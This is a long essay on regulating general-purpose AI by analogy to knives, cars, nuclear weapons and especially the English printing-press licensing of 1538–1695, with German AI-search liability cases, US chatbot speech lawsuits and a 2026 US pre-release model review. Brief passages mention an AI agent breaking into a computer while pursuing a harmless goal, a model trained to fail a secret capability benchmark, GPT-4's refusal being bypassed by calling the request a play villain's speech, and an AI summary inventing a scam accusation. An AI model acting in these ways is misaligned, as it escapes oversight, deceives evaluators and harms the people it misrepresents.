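# Knives, cameras, printing presses, encryption and firearms as models for regulating general-purpose AI

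## How a comparison with a tool becomes a rule for AI

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, making images and operating software, without being built for any one of them. Governments have been writing rules for it since about 2023, and people who argue over those rules often use an older technology as a guide. The most common comparisons are with the printing press, the camera, the knife, the gun, and encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. People who compare AI to a kitchen knife usually want the law to punish those who misuse it and leave its makers alone, while people who compare it to a gun usually want checks on buyers or duties on makers.

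Household goods and medicines also serve as models for AI rules. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, complained in October 2026 that AI faces fewer enforceable safety rules than milk or washing machines (Mills, 2026, *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*). In the same month Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, asked for something like the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). The products they chose are already subject to the kind of rule that each man wants for AI.

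### One model, many tasks

The core of a general-purpose AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that a developer adjusts by training on large amounts of text, images and code. With the same weights, the model can draft a contract, translate a poem or find a bug in a computer program, depending on the user's request.

Developers offer models in two ways. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, stays on a company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The company can log those requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and change the model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware, retrain it and share copies, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

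People increasingly use AI models as agents. Given a goal, an agent uses software to pursue it, opening files, running commands, checking the result and trying again. The user may look only at the end product. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide loan applications and execute financial trades with very little human involvement.

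### From source to target

Philosophers call the familiar side of an analogy the source and the new side the target. An argument by analogy infers from known similarities between the two that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they also had inhabitants.

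Reid's list of likenesses was accurate but gave little support to the conclusion. Counting similarities is a poor test of an analogy because many of them are irrelevant to the conclusion. Nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for separating valid analogies from invalid ones, but philosophers have tests that a critic can apply case by case. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set an analogy out as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Likenesses run across the table, while causes and other connections run down each column. Hesse held that an analogy needs both, so the feature being carried over must have a causal link to the features that the two sides share. She also required that the target not lack anything essential to how the source works. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, for instance, but the total amount of a fluid stays constant. On Hesse's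 view, the analogy became unacceptable once they found that the amount of heat does not.

Hesse's conditions are too strict for some good analogies, including most of those in mathematics, where the relations are not causal. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two looser tests in 2010. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, and there must be no critical difference, meaning one that would break the same connection in the target. Even a striking difference does not weaken the analogy if it plays no part in that connection.

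Legal reasoning works in much the same way. *Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) describes how lawyers note what an old case and a new one have in common, find the principle that explains how the law treats the old one, and apply that principle to the new one. Finding the principle is the hard part. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. The court reasoned that a careless maker could foreseeably hurt a consumer who had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair brought down a lift. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects. It made no difference that a crane looks far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger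 beer does.

Two things are analogous only with respect to a particular question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a knife, which is like a gun if the legal question is about weapons and like a teaspoon if it is about tableware. The entry adds that an analogy, unlike a precedent, never binds a court, but gives it a reason, strong or weak, to weigh along with others.

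An argument that uses an analogy to justify a rule for AI has several steps. Lawmakers imposed a rule on the thing AI is compared to, for reasons that depended on certain features of that thing. AI has the same features, so the reasons apply to AI, and so should the rule. An opponent can dispute any step, including the first. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an essay that works through the case "regulate AI as we regulate cigarettes", points out that some listeners will deny that governments are right to regulate cigarettes.

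### Drivers need a licence, so should AI users?

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal, would require people to hold a licence before using AI systems, in addition to any rules for developers.

A writer in Times Higher Education suggests that drivers need licences because incompetent drivers kill people. Licences also identify drivers to the authorities, which was their original function in Britain. Healthcare Management's *Learning to drive AI* starts its discussion of AI from 1903, when Britain introduced driving licences, but those licences required no test. The driving test became compulsory only in 1935. The modern licence therefore has two purposes, competence and identification, and they do not apply equally well to AI.

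The case for testing competence is weaker for chatbots than for cars, because an unskilled driver endangers strangers within minutes, while an unskilled chatbot user mostly ends up with a badly written letter. Professional incompetence can ruin people too, and the Times Higher Education article, written by an accounting teacher, cites Enron and Wirecard as examples. But in medicine, law and accounting, the state or the profession already tests practitioners, whatever tools they use. The worst things people might do with AI, such as large-scale fraud or attacks on computer networks, require bad intentions. A skills test would not filter out people who have them, and might even help them.

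A test also needs a definite task. Driving is close to a single task, yet Woodard (2026), in *America Needs More Types Of Driver's Licenses, Not Just Better Driver's Ed*, wants more kinds of licence. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks for an examiner to work from, and with an agent it is also unclear who should take the test. Yesil (2026), in *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers*, treats medical software as the learner, but a learner's permit for software is a rule about products, closer to Hinton's drug approval than to a driving licence.

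A licence to use AI would also be harder to enforce than a driver's licence. Police can stop a car and check the driver's licence, and a company that hosts a model could ask for a licence at login, but nobody can check the owner of a downloaded copy. The Open University Business School notes that users blocked by a provider can turn to an open model, and the driver's licence proposal concedes that licensing has sometimes pushed whole trades onto the black market.

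The identification reason applies better to AI. A hosted provider can tie an account to a person about as easily as clerks in 1903 could tie a car to its driver, and investigators would have the same use for the record. The driving comparison therefore gives decent support to a rule that users be identified, which proponents of the comparison seldom ask for, but rather weak support to a general test for users.

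### Four features and six points of control

The licence example ran into trouble over four features of AI, and these four bear on most of the other comparisons as well.

Scale is the number of acts or copies that one user or provider can produce with little extra effort or expense. Police and courts deal with wrongs one at a time, which is tolerable when each wrong takes an offender some effort, but not when one person can send a hundred thousand individually written fraudulent messages in an afternoon. Scale can also help a regulator, because a company can correct a fault in a hosted model for every user at once, which a knife-maker cannot do with its knives.

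Autonomy is the degree to which a thing chooses and carries out steps that its user did not specify. Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they chose to do. If an AI agent with a harmless goal breaks into a computer along the way, its user may not have chosen the break-in, and a rule that applies only to users will not cover the case.

Generality is the number of different kinds of task an object can do. An inspector can test a washing machine for leaks and electric shocks because everyone knows what it is for, but someone testing a general-purpose model can check only the uses they think of. Generality also makes bans more disruptive, because banning the object prevents all its lawful uses along with the harmful ones. Officials call an object dual-use when nobody can separate its lawful uses from its harmful ones by looking at it.

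The case for stepping in early grows with the severity of the worst realistic outcome and with how little skill and money it takes to cause it. Punishment afterwards is often enough for harms that a court can compensate, but it is a poor answer to a single act that could kill thousands of people.

"Early" and "late" refer to the places where a rule can take hold. Cars have rules at almost all of them:

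| Point of control | For cars | For general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Seatbelts, crumple zones | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Sale | Approval of a new model of car | Independent tests before release |
| Possession | Registration and number plates | Limits on who may hold model weights |
| Publication | Hardly any | Limits on posting weights online, or on AI-made text and images |
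| Use | Driving licences, speed limits | Bans on particular uses, identity checks on accounts |
| Liability afterwards | Damages and compulsory insurance | Lawsuits against users, or against developers for what users did |

"Regulate AI like cars" could mean any row of the table. Smith's comparison of AI with washing machines is similarly loose. According to Mills, Smith wants mandatory reports when AI causes harm, emergency brakes that can shut down rogue systems, and government-led evaluation before release. Washing machines go through safety checks before they reach the shops, so the comparison supports evaluation before release. It offers little support for emergency brakes, because washing machines do not go rogue. The table also does not cover some safety measures. The Open University Business School credits a good part of the improvement in road safety to motorways, barriers and roundabouts,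 which changed neither the car nor the driver.

### "Tool" among 55 comparisons

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, is the widest survey of these comparisons. It collects 55 analogies and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. "Tool" is in the group about relations, along with "animal", "slave" and "legal entity". Maas says that calling AI a tool treats it as having no standing of its own and leaves only questions of reliability and engineering. Calling it an agent raises questions about incentives and whether it serves the person it acts for. Calling it a weapon, outside the military, raises concerns about proliferation, traceability and terrorism. Knives and guns are both tools in ordinary speech, but comparing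 AI to a gun instead of a knife changes which problems need solving.

Treating computers as tools has shaped decisions before. During anti-American campaigns in the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet scientists came to see computers only as tools for human thought, not as machines that might think, and their research moved towards managing large systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "artificial intelligence" until 1987.

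Maas gives three warnings about analogies that people adopt without reflection. Any new technology allows several analogies, each supporting a different account of how to regulate it, and settling on one hides the rest. An analogy can also leave out a key trait of the technology or suggest traits it lacks. Finally, analogies can keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms. Regulators who think of AI as a product, for example, may overlook risks that arise during development, before there is a product to inspect, and harms to rights that do not look like consumer injuries. A poor description does more lasting damage once it is written into law. The Outer Space Treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union later developed a system that could place them in space without technically putting them in orbit.

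Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call the habit of regulating AI by comparison an "analogy trap". Policymakers who see AI as a product favour safety checks at the point of sale, those who see it as a platform favour content moderation, and those who see it as infrastructure favour testing and certification. The result is overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules, most of which apply late in a system's life. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems now act as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies, rather than as instruments. Their criticism of the tool comparison is fair for AI agents. But their proposed replacement is also an analogy, since it asks lawmakers to think of AI as they already think of states and firms, and it needs the same testing as the others.

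### How much an analogy can prove

Some writers would give up arguing by analogy. Matthew Barnett's essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* objects that people offer analogies as if they were arguments, often without a worked-out model of AI behind them. Analogies are also easy for either side to produce. Those who fear AI compare it with nuclear weapons, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared it with the ballpoint pen. A reader who replied to Barnett accepted most of this and suggested treating analogies as low-grade evidence, ranked below explicit models and uncontroversial statistics. On this view, it is fair to answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, provided that both sides then examine which similarities matter. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* does this for a single comparison, contrasting the mandatory reporting systems and laboratory standards for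 dangerous germs with the lack of anything similar for AI.

Legal scholars have argued for decades about reasoning by analogy. *Bad beginnings* (Alexander, 1996) called analogical reasoning in law a fantasy. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) replied to such sceptics that seeing the relevant likeness is a skill that depends on knowledge and training. *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* (Sherwin, 1999) claimed no special logical force for the practice, but defended it because it draws on the work of many judges over time and keeps legal change gradual. These defences help courts more than they help a politician on a panel, because a judge who extends the snail case can check the extension against a long run of decisions, while a speaker who says that AI is just a knife usually has no comparable record to check against.

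A harder objection is that once somebody has found the reason behind the old rule and shown that it applies to AI, the argument can go straight from the reason to the conclusion without the old rule. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* raises this objection and answers that the older case is still useful as evidence, as an aid to intuition, or as a check on consistency. Evidence is the most valuable of these uses. Licensing, bans and export controls sound reasonable in the abstract, and the history of cars or guns shows whether people obeyed them and what they cost, which is useful to know even where the comparison with AI is poor.

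In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that look to nuclear weapons and nuclear power for lessons about AI, Hatz (2025) makes the fullest case for learning from a poor comparison. The two fields differ in nearly every way that matters to a regulator. Nuclear material is physical while AI is software, states ran the early nuclear programmes while private companies lead in AI, and Hiroshima produced a shared sense of danger that AI lacks. Hatz finds that the comparison was still useful. It gave researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence. It made bold proposals respectable, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. It also gave them a failure to learn from, because the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for such a body, which seemed to lock in American dominance. Some researchers expect rivals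 to reject any AI agreement that would do the same for one country.

Several of the works that Hatz reviewed apply part of a nuclear rule to AI. Inspectors control nuclear weapons largely by controlling uranium and plutonium, and some researchers would control advanced AI through the specialised chips that developers need for training. The reasoning partly carries over, because chips are physical objects that few companies make. But chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and a trained model has no nuclear counterpart, because anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without having owned the chips that trained it.

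## The printing press: licensing from 1538 to 1695, and AI that writes

Of the five technologies people most often compare with AI, the printing press was the first to go through a long fight over regulation. William Caxton set up England's first press in 1476, and for more than two centuries the Crown, the Church and the book trade argued over who could print and what. At various times England restricted the number of presses, which towns could have them, who could run them and what they could print. By 1695 it had dropped nearly all of these controls.

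### Permission to print

The English Church licensed books before anyone in England printed them. After followers of the reformer John Wyclif began to circulate the Bible in English, a church council at Oxford in 1407 forbade the schools to use any theology by Wyclif, or by anyone since his time, until university examiners had approved it. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, traces every English system for controlling the content of books, up to 1641, back to these rules. The rules suited a time when a scribe took months to copy a book. Harvey thinks the later controls failed largely because the Tudors applied a scheme designed for manuscripts to printing presses, which could quickly put a text before many readers.

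In November 1538, a proclamation by Henry VIII required printers and importers to get the Crown's approval for each book in English before it reached readers. Members of the Privy Council (the king's closest advisers) or other people he appointed had to examine a book before it could be printed, and nobody could import English books from foreign presses without the king's permission. Henry had broken with Rome four years earlier and wanted to decide which religious ideas his subjects met.

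The proclamation came with no staff to enforce it. In 1557 Mary I and her husband Philip gave that job, by royal charter, to the Stationers' Company, a London guild of booksellers, binders and printers. Only its members and people with special royal permission could then print in England. The company's officers could search premises, seize illegal books and jail offenders. The charter controlled who entered the trade, whatever they meant to print. It gave Mary, a Catholic, a way to suppress Protestant pamphlets at no cost, and it gave the stationers a national monopoly. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed the charter two years later, and the company went on to search for books she disliked. Members also entered their titles in a company register, which stopped other members from printing the same book.

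The next two measures came from the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury. Its decree of 1586 confined printing to London and one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. It banned new presses until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought there were few enough, and required them or their deputies to read nearly every book before it was printed. The decree of 1637 cut the number of master printers to twenty, required each to put up a bond of £300, and divided the reading by subject, giving law books to judges and books on history and politics to secretaries of state. Harvey points out that the Stationers' Company had asked for both decrees, and argues that the decrees controlled the industry far more than they controlled content. Established printers gained most, because the limits on presses restricted their competitors.

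Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the court's licensing decree lapsed. Pamphlets multiplied as the country moved towards civil war. The stationers petitioned for protection, and in June 1643 Parliament restored licensing and appointed its own licensers.

John Milton attacked the new order in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet in the form of a speech to Parliament, which he published without a licence. He called licensing an invention of the Catholic Inquisition. He argued that it would not keep out bad ideas, because they also travel by word of mouth and in books already in circulation. It also required licensers wise enough to judge every book, and he thought men that wise would not want so tedious a job. He warned that licensing would suppress truths that looked like errors at first, and believed truth would win in open argument. He still accepted that the authorities could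 punish authors and burn harmful books after publication, and he would not have tolerated Catholic works. He also suspected that booksellers with monopolies to protect were behind the order. Parliament ignored him, and by 1651 he was the licenser of a government newspaper.

After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 put most of the 1637 decree into statute. It kept the limit of twenty master printers, the division of subjects among licensers and the role of the Stationers' Company, and it let the king's messengers search houses for illegal presses. The Crown, the bishops and the leading stationers all benefited. Parliament first passed the Act for two years and then kept renewing it, except for a lapse from 1679 to 1685.

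### Why licensing ended

In 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew the Act. The philosopher John Locke had given a friend in the Commons, Edward Clarke, arguments against it, mostly about trade. Locke complained that the Stationers' monopoly on Latin classics gave scholars bad editions at high prices. Clarke took the House of Lords a list of eighteen reasons against renewal, including that importers had to leave crates of books in the customs house until a licenser inspected them, that licensers could charge whatever fees they liked, and that the Act left some penalties undefined. The historian Thomas Macaulay later observed that the list contained nothing about whether licensing was right in principle.

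Politics also mattered, because two parties now competed for office and each had reason to fear a licenser from the other. Milton had expected no wise man to want the job, and it had now become dangerous as well. In 1693 the Commons ordered the arrest of the licenser Edmund Bohun for approving a pamphlet arguing that William III ruled by conquest.

Several bills to restore licensing failed over the next few years. The government still prosecuted printers after publication, for seditious libel, blasphemy or treason, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers. But anyone could now open a press in any town, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702.

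When the stationers lost their monopoly, they also lost their protection against unauthorised copies. They first asked Parliament to bring licensing back. When that failed, they argued that authors needed protection, and Parliament passed the Statute of Anne in 1710. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever had bought the rights, the sole right to print it for fourteen years, with another fourteen if the author was still alive. It restrained rival printers, and only after they had copied something. Its declared aim was to benefit authors, though booksellers usually bought the rights and collected most of the money.

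Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, examined these measures from the late fifteenth century to the early eighteenth. The Crown at first encouraged printing, then increasingly constrained it. Interest groups bargained over the rules, and lawmakers corrected them only after printing had caused disruptive side effects. Money influenced the results throughout, and Cinar concludes that a group needed both economic power and a direct stake in the technology to influence the rules. The stationers had both. Milton had a stake but no money behind him, and his pamphlet changed nothing at the time. Half a century later, complaints about prices and delayed imports helped to end the Licensing Act. If this pattern holds for AI, developers will have a strong influence on the rules, while people defamed by chatbots will have a weak one because they have a stake but little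 money.

### AI as the latest press

People who compare AI with the printing press mostly want to reassure their audience that society will adapt, or to persuade lawmakers to regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology itself.

Ada Palmer, a historian of censorship at the University of Chicago, takes a reassuring view of AI. Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, treats it as the newest in a series of information technologies that began with better paper and woodblocks. She notes that a London printing of Luther's *Ninety-Five Theses* appeared only seventeen days after Luther made them public in Wittenberg, when people could still remember scribes taking six months over one book. Each new medium produced new kinds of fakery, she says, and people learned to see through them. She worries more about how governments handle the change. Scribes and typists lost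 their livings to earlier inventions, and she wants safety nets and a better copyright system for the artists and writers whom AI will displace. The adaptation she describes did happen, but it took generations, and Europe went through more than a century of religious wars while adapting to print, so a society could eventually adapt to AI and still suffer badly on the way.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares open AI models with the printing press in *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024). Other printers could copy Gutenberg's design, and within fifty years every major European city had a printing house. One estimate found more than 8,000 open models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wheeler argues that nobody can dictate the behaviour of thousands of models, so regulators should watch for effects such as fraud, discrimination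 and loss of privacy. He proposes audits and transparency rules for this, and new expert agencies to handle unforeseen problems.

Wheeler's historical example is Pope Leo X, who could not control the presses and so, in 1515, forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. This is a poor precedent for what Wheeler wants, because Leo's rule required every text to be checked in advance. The English Crown, however, limited the number of presses for more than a century with some success, because a press is heavy and needs metal type, and after 1637 only four founders could legally cast type. A copied file of model weights is much easier to hide, so Wheeler's advice is reasonable for open-weight models. It is weaker for hosted models, because a few companies run the strongest ones on their own servers, which resembles England's twenty master printers more than Gutenberg's Europe.

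The most developed theory behind the comparison is "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", which the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published in *Science* in 2025. They think it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents, and instead class them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. A model condenses what many people have written, much as a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. If they are right, the urgent questions about AI are like those that followed print, such as how to divide the money between writers and the owners of the machines, and whether everyone will end up reading much the same thing. Rules about libel, copyright and editorial responsibility would then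 matter more than rules for containing a machine with goals of its own.

### A press cannot write a book

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the main objection to this comparison in *Nexus* (2024). A press could print as many Bibles as its owner wanted, but it could not write a commentary on the Bible or decide which book to print next. AI can compose new text and make choices, so Harari calls it an agent and the press a tool. In every earlier information system, a human had to write each text and decide to pass it on.

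Defenders of the comparison can answer that a model's sentences come from patterns in human writing, and that someone normally asks for them. They can add that a printed text was seldom purely its author's. Typesetters altered wording, pirate printers merged editions, and early newspapers consisted largely of items copied from other newspapers. The law held the printer or publisher responsible for such texts.

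This answer explains where the material comes from, but not who chose a particular sentence. One of Palmer's own examples weakens her comparison. She asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a speech in favour of taking the vote away from the poor, and it wrote one. GPT-4 refused until she told it that the speech was for the villain of a play. Many printers turned down jobs, a decision their presses could not make. GPT-4's refusal came from OpenAI's training, a choice the company had made for millions of users at once. A hosted chatbot therefore does the work of a whole printing house, including its hired writers, editor and press. Comparing chatbots with printing houses works better than comparing them with presses, and it suggests where to look for someone to hold responsible.

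### Who answers for the words

Disputes over printed matter left the law with different rules for publishers, booksellers and carriers. A publisher chooses what to print and is liable for it much as the author is. A bookseller cannot read every book in stock, and is usually liable only after learning that a book is unlawful. A carrier, such as a telephone company, passes on whatever its customers say and has almost no liability for it. For years courts treated search engines somewhat like booksellers. In Germany, an operator that listed links to other people's pages was an indirect wrongdoer, liable only after being notified of an obvious violation.

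AI summaries strain this rule. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a Munich regional court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results. A publishing house and its subsidiary had found that a search for the company's name plus the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's own autocomplete suggested, produced an answer beginning "Yes". The overview then described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent changes of name. Its top cited source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

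The court held that Google was directly liable because the overview was its own statement. Google had presented the results in its own words and under its own headings, and included advice on what to do next. More importantly, some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Search engines had been treated leniently because an operator cannot check the truth of millions of other people's pages, and because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The court found that neither reason applied to the overview, since Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it and people could still search without summaries.

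Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even though readers could turn to the article inside. They also recognized that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusation. The publishers won an interim order, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but no damages. The court left open whether a provider's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because these publishers had complained in February and Google had not fixed the problem.

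Google says its AI Overviews are meant to reflect information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). It announced an appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

A Berlin court agreed with Google's position four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court rejected the claim. It thought an ordinary user would see the answers as a new format for search results, and it found that the operator did not steer the content, which depended on what other people had published.

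The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the cases differed. The Berlin court was deciding whether the operator had used the perfume names in its own advertising, a trademark question that is narrower than whether it had made a statement. The summaries in that case passed on comparisons between the imitations and the originals that people had published on other websites, while the Munich overview made an accusation that no person had written. Passing on what people wrote is close to what a press does, but Harari says a press cannot produce a claim that no person has written. A rule based on this distinction would treat a faithful summary more like a bookseller's stock and an invented claim like a publisher's own words. It would not resolve the courts' disagreement about control. The Munich court held that only Google could influence its algorithms, while the Berlin court held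 that Google did not determine what the answers contained.

Other German courts have leaned towards Munich's approach. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle, and a Hamm judgment on which the Federal Court of Justice may still rule. Vetrugno sees these courts converging, but leaves out Berlin. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), prefers the Berlin approach and fears that automatic liability would push providers into removing too much. It still advises companies to set up procedures for investigating complaints and correcting answers. This is roughly the bookseller's duty, except that on Munich's reasoning a provider cannot wait for a violation to be obvious.

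### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, so a company held responsible as a publisher might also expect that protection.

The leading American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app let users talk to invented characters. She alleged that its chatbots had caused the death of her fourteen-year-old son. The company replied that the First Amendment barred all of her claims. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) records that the company compared its characters with the computer-controlled characters in video games. Garcia's lawyers answered that speech requires a person who means to say something. They relied on an old case about a talking cat called Blackie. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit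 analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, an appeals court remarked in that case that Blackie could speak for himself. The company considered the comparison misplaced.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. As Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* explains, she wanted to know how chatbots resembled protected media in the respects that matter to the First Amendment, and she found that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot.) Philosophers likewise require an analogy to rest on relevant similarities.

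She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a record of court filings, reports that she also let the product claims proceed over defects in the app's design, such as missing age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

This case will not produce a final answer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Character Technologies, once worth more than a billion dollars, declared bankruptcy in October. Garcia's side dropped the suit for good three days after the filing. The question has already come up again in federal court, where a widow is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says that ChatGPT helped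 a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

Free-speech advocates disliked the Garcia ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, which litigates for free expression, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the ruling with a Georgia state court decision that suggested chatbot output could be expressive. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the output is speech, and that letting the government decide which answers AI may give is clearly worse than treating it as speech.

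Barthold's worry applies even if a chatbot has no opinions, because English licensing harmed readers as well as authors, and readers lose just as much when a censor blocks a useful text that a machine wrote. Users' right to receive speech therefore looks like firmer ground for protection than any right of the model's. Relying on that right would also leave room for ordinary liability, since readers have little interest in receiving false accusations against a publishing house. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that neither extreme answer is right, that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive, and that the largest danger is officials trying to control the information and viewpoints people encounter.

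### Reviewing words and reviewing capabilities

Press licensing is the usual example of what American courts call a prior restraint, an official barrier that stops a publication before it appears. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that the liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". American judges still treat such restraints as the hardest speech rules to justify. Since June 2026 the US government has had a procedure for examining powerful AI models before release, and critics have begun to call it licensing.

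On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release. It told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model counts as covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. The order says that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers this the most important clause in the text. Just Security points out that the president could not have imposed compulsory permits without authority from Congress.

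In practice, the government soon went further than the wording. Within weeks it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as preapproval that companies could not refuse. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, reached much the same view. So did the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which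 notes that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

| | Licensing Act of 1662 | US framework of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | The text of each book | A model's ability to attack computer systems |
| Who examines it | Bishops, judges and ministers, by subject | National security agencies |
| When | Before each printing | Before a model's release |
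| Standard | Vague, but printed in the Act | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework |
| Legal force | Statute with penalties | Voluntary on paper |

The difference in the first row is large. A licenser in 1662 read a book to see whether it contradicted the Church or insulted the king, and refused it because of what readers might come to believe. An agency that tests whether a model can break into a power company's network is judging an ability, and the opinions the model expresses do not affect the result. Milton's central argument, that a censor will suppress truths along with errors, therefore has little force against the test. Milton accepted punishing harmful books after publication, but that approach does not help much here either, because courts cannot undo the harm caused by disabling a hospital's network.

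Unlike holding back a heretical pamphlet in the seventeenth century, holding back a new model for a few weeks can also give software makers time to repair some of the flaws it can find, if they learn of those flaws early. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry can share information about such flaws and their repair.

Words and capabilities are not always separate, though. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article was plainly speech, but the government objected to what readers might be able to do with it. It dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information. An AI model can write such articles on request, so testing its abilities partly means testing what it will tell people.

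Other complaints about licensers apply almost unchanged to AI. Officials with a veto can use it for purposes other than the stated one. The James Madison Institute warns that an executive branch standing between a company and its revenue can extract concessions, which could come to include limits on speech. It cites China, whose government decides which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. China's system is much closer to the 1662 Act than the American test is, but the secrecy of the American framework makes the warning harder to dismiss. A printer refused a licence in 1662 could at least read the statute, and Clarke could take a list of its faults to the Lords. A company that has formally volunteered has little to challenge in court, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials held a model back because of its hacking ability or because they disliked its maker.

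Milton's argument that licensing does not work is also somewhat persuasive. Illegal presses and imports from the Netherlands supplied English readers with what the licensers refused, and today's equivalents are foreign models and downloadable weights. RANE thinks the restrictions benefit Chinese developers. But a review that delays only the strongest models can still do some good while weaker ones circulate freely, as long as the strongest can do things the others cannot.

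The commercial side has changed more. The Stationers' Company asked for licensing and grew rich on it, whereas OpenAI objected to its restrictions but accepted them. OpenAI could come to benefit if the review lasts, because a large company can spare staff to deal with security agencies and a newcomer often cannot. Organisations on the government's vetted list also have an advantage over competitors left waiting. Publishing the framework, with a deadline for each review and a right of appeal, would address much of this. Parts of the benchmark would still have to stay secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them.

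## The camera and the video recorder: copying and privacy from 1884, and AI that makes images

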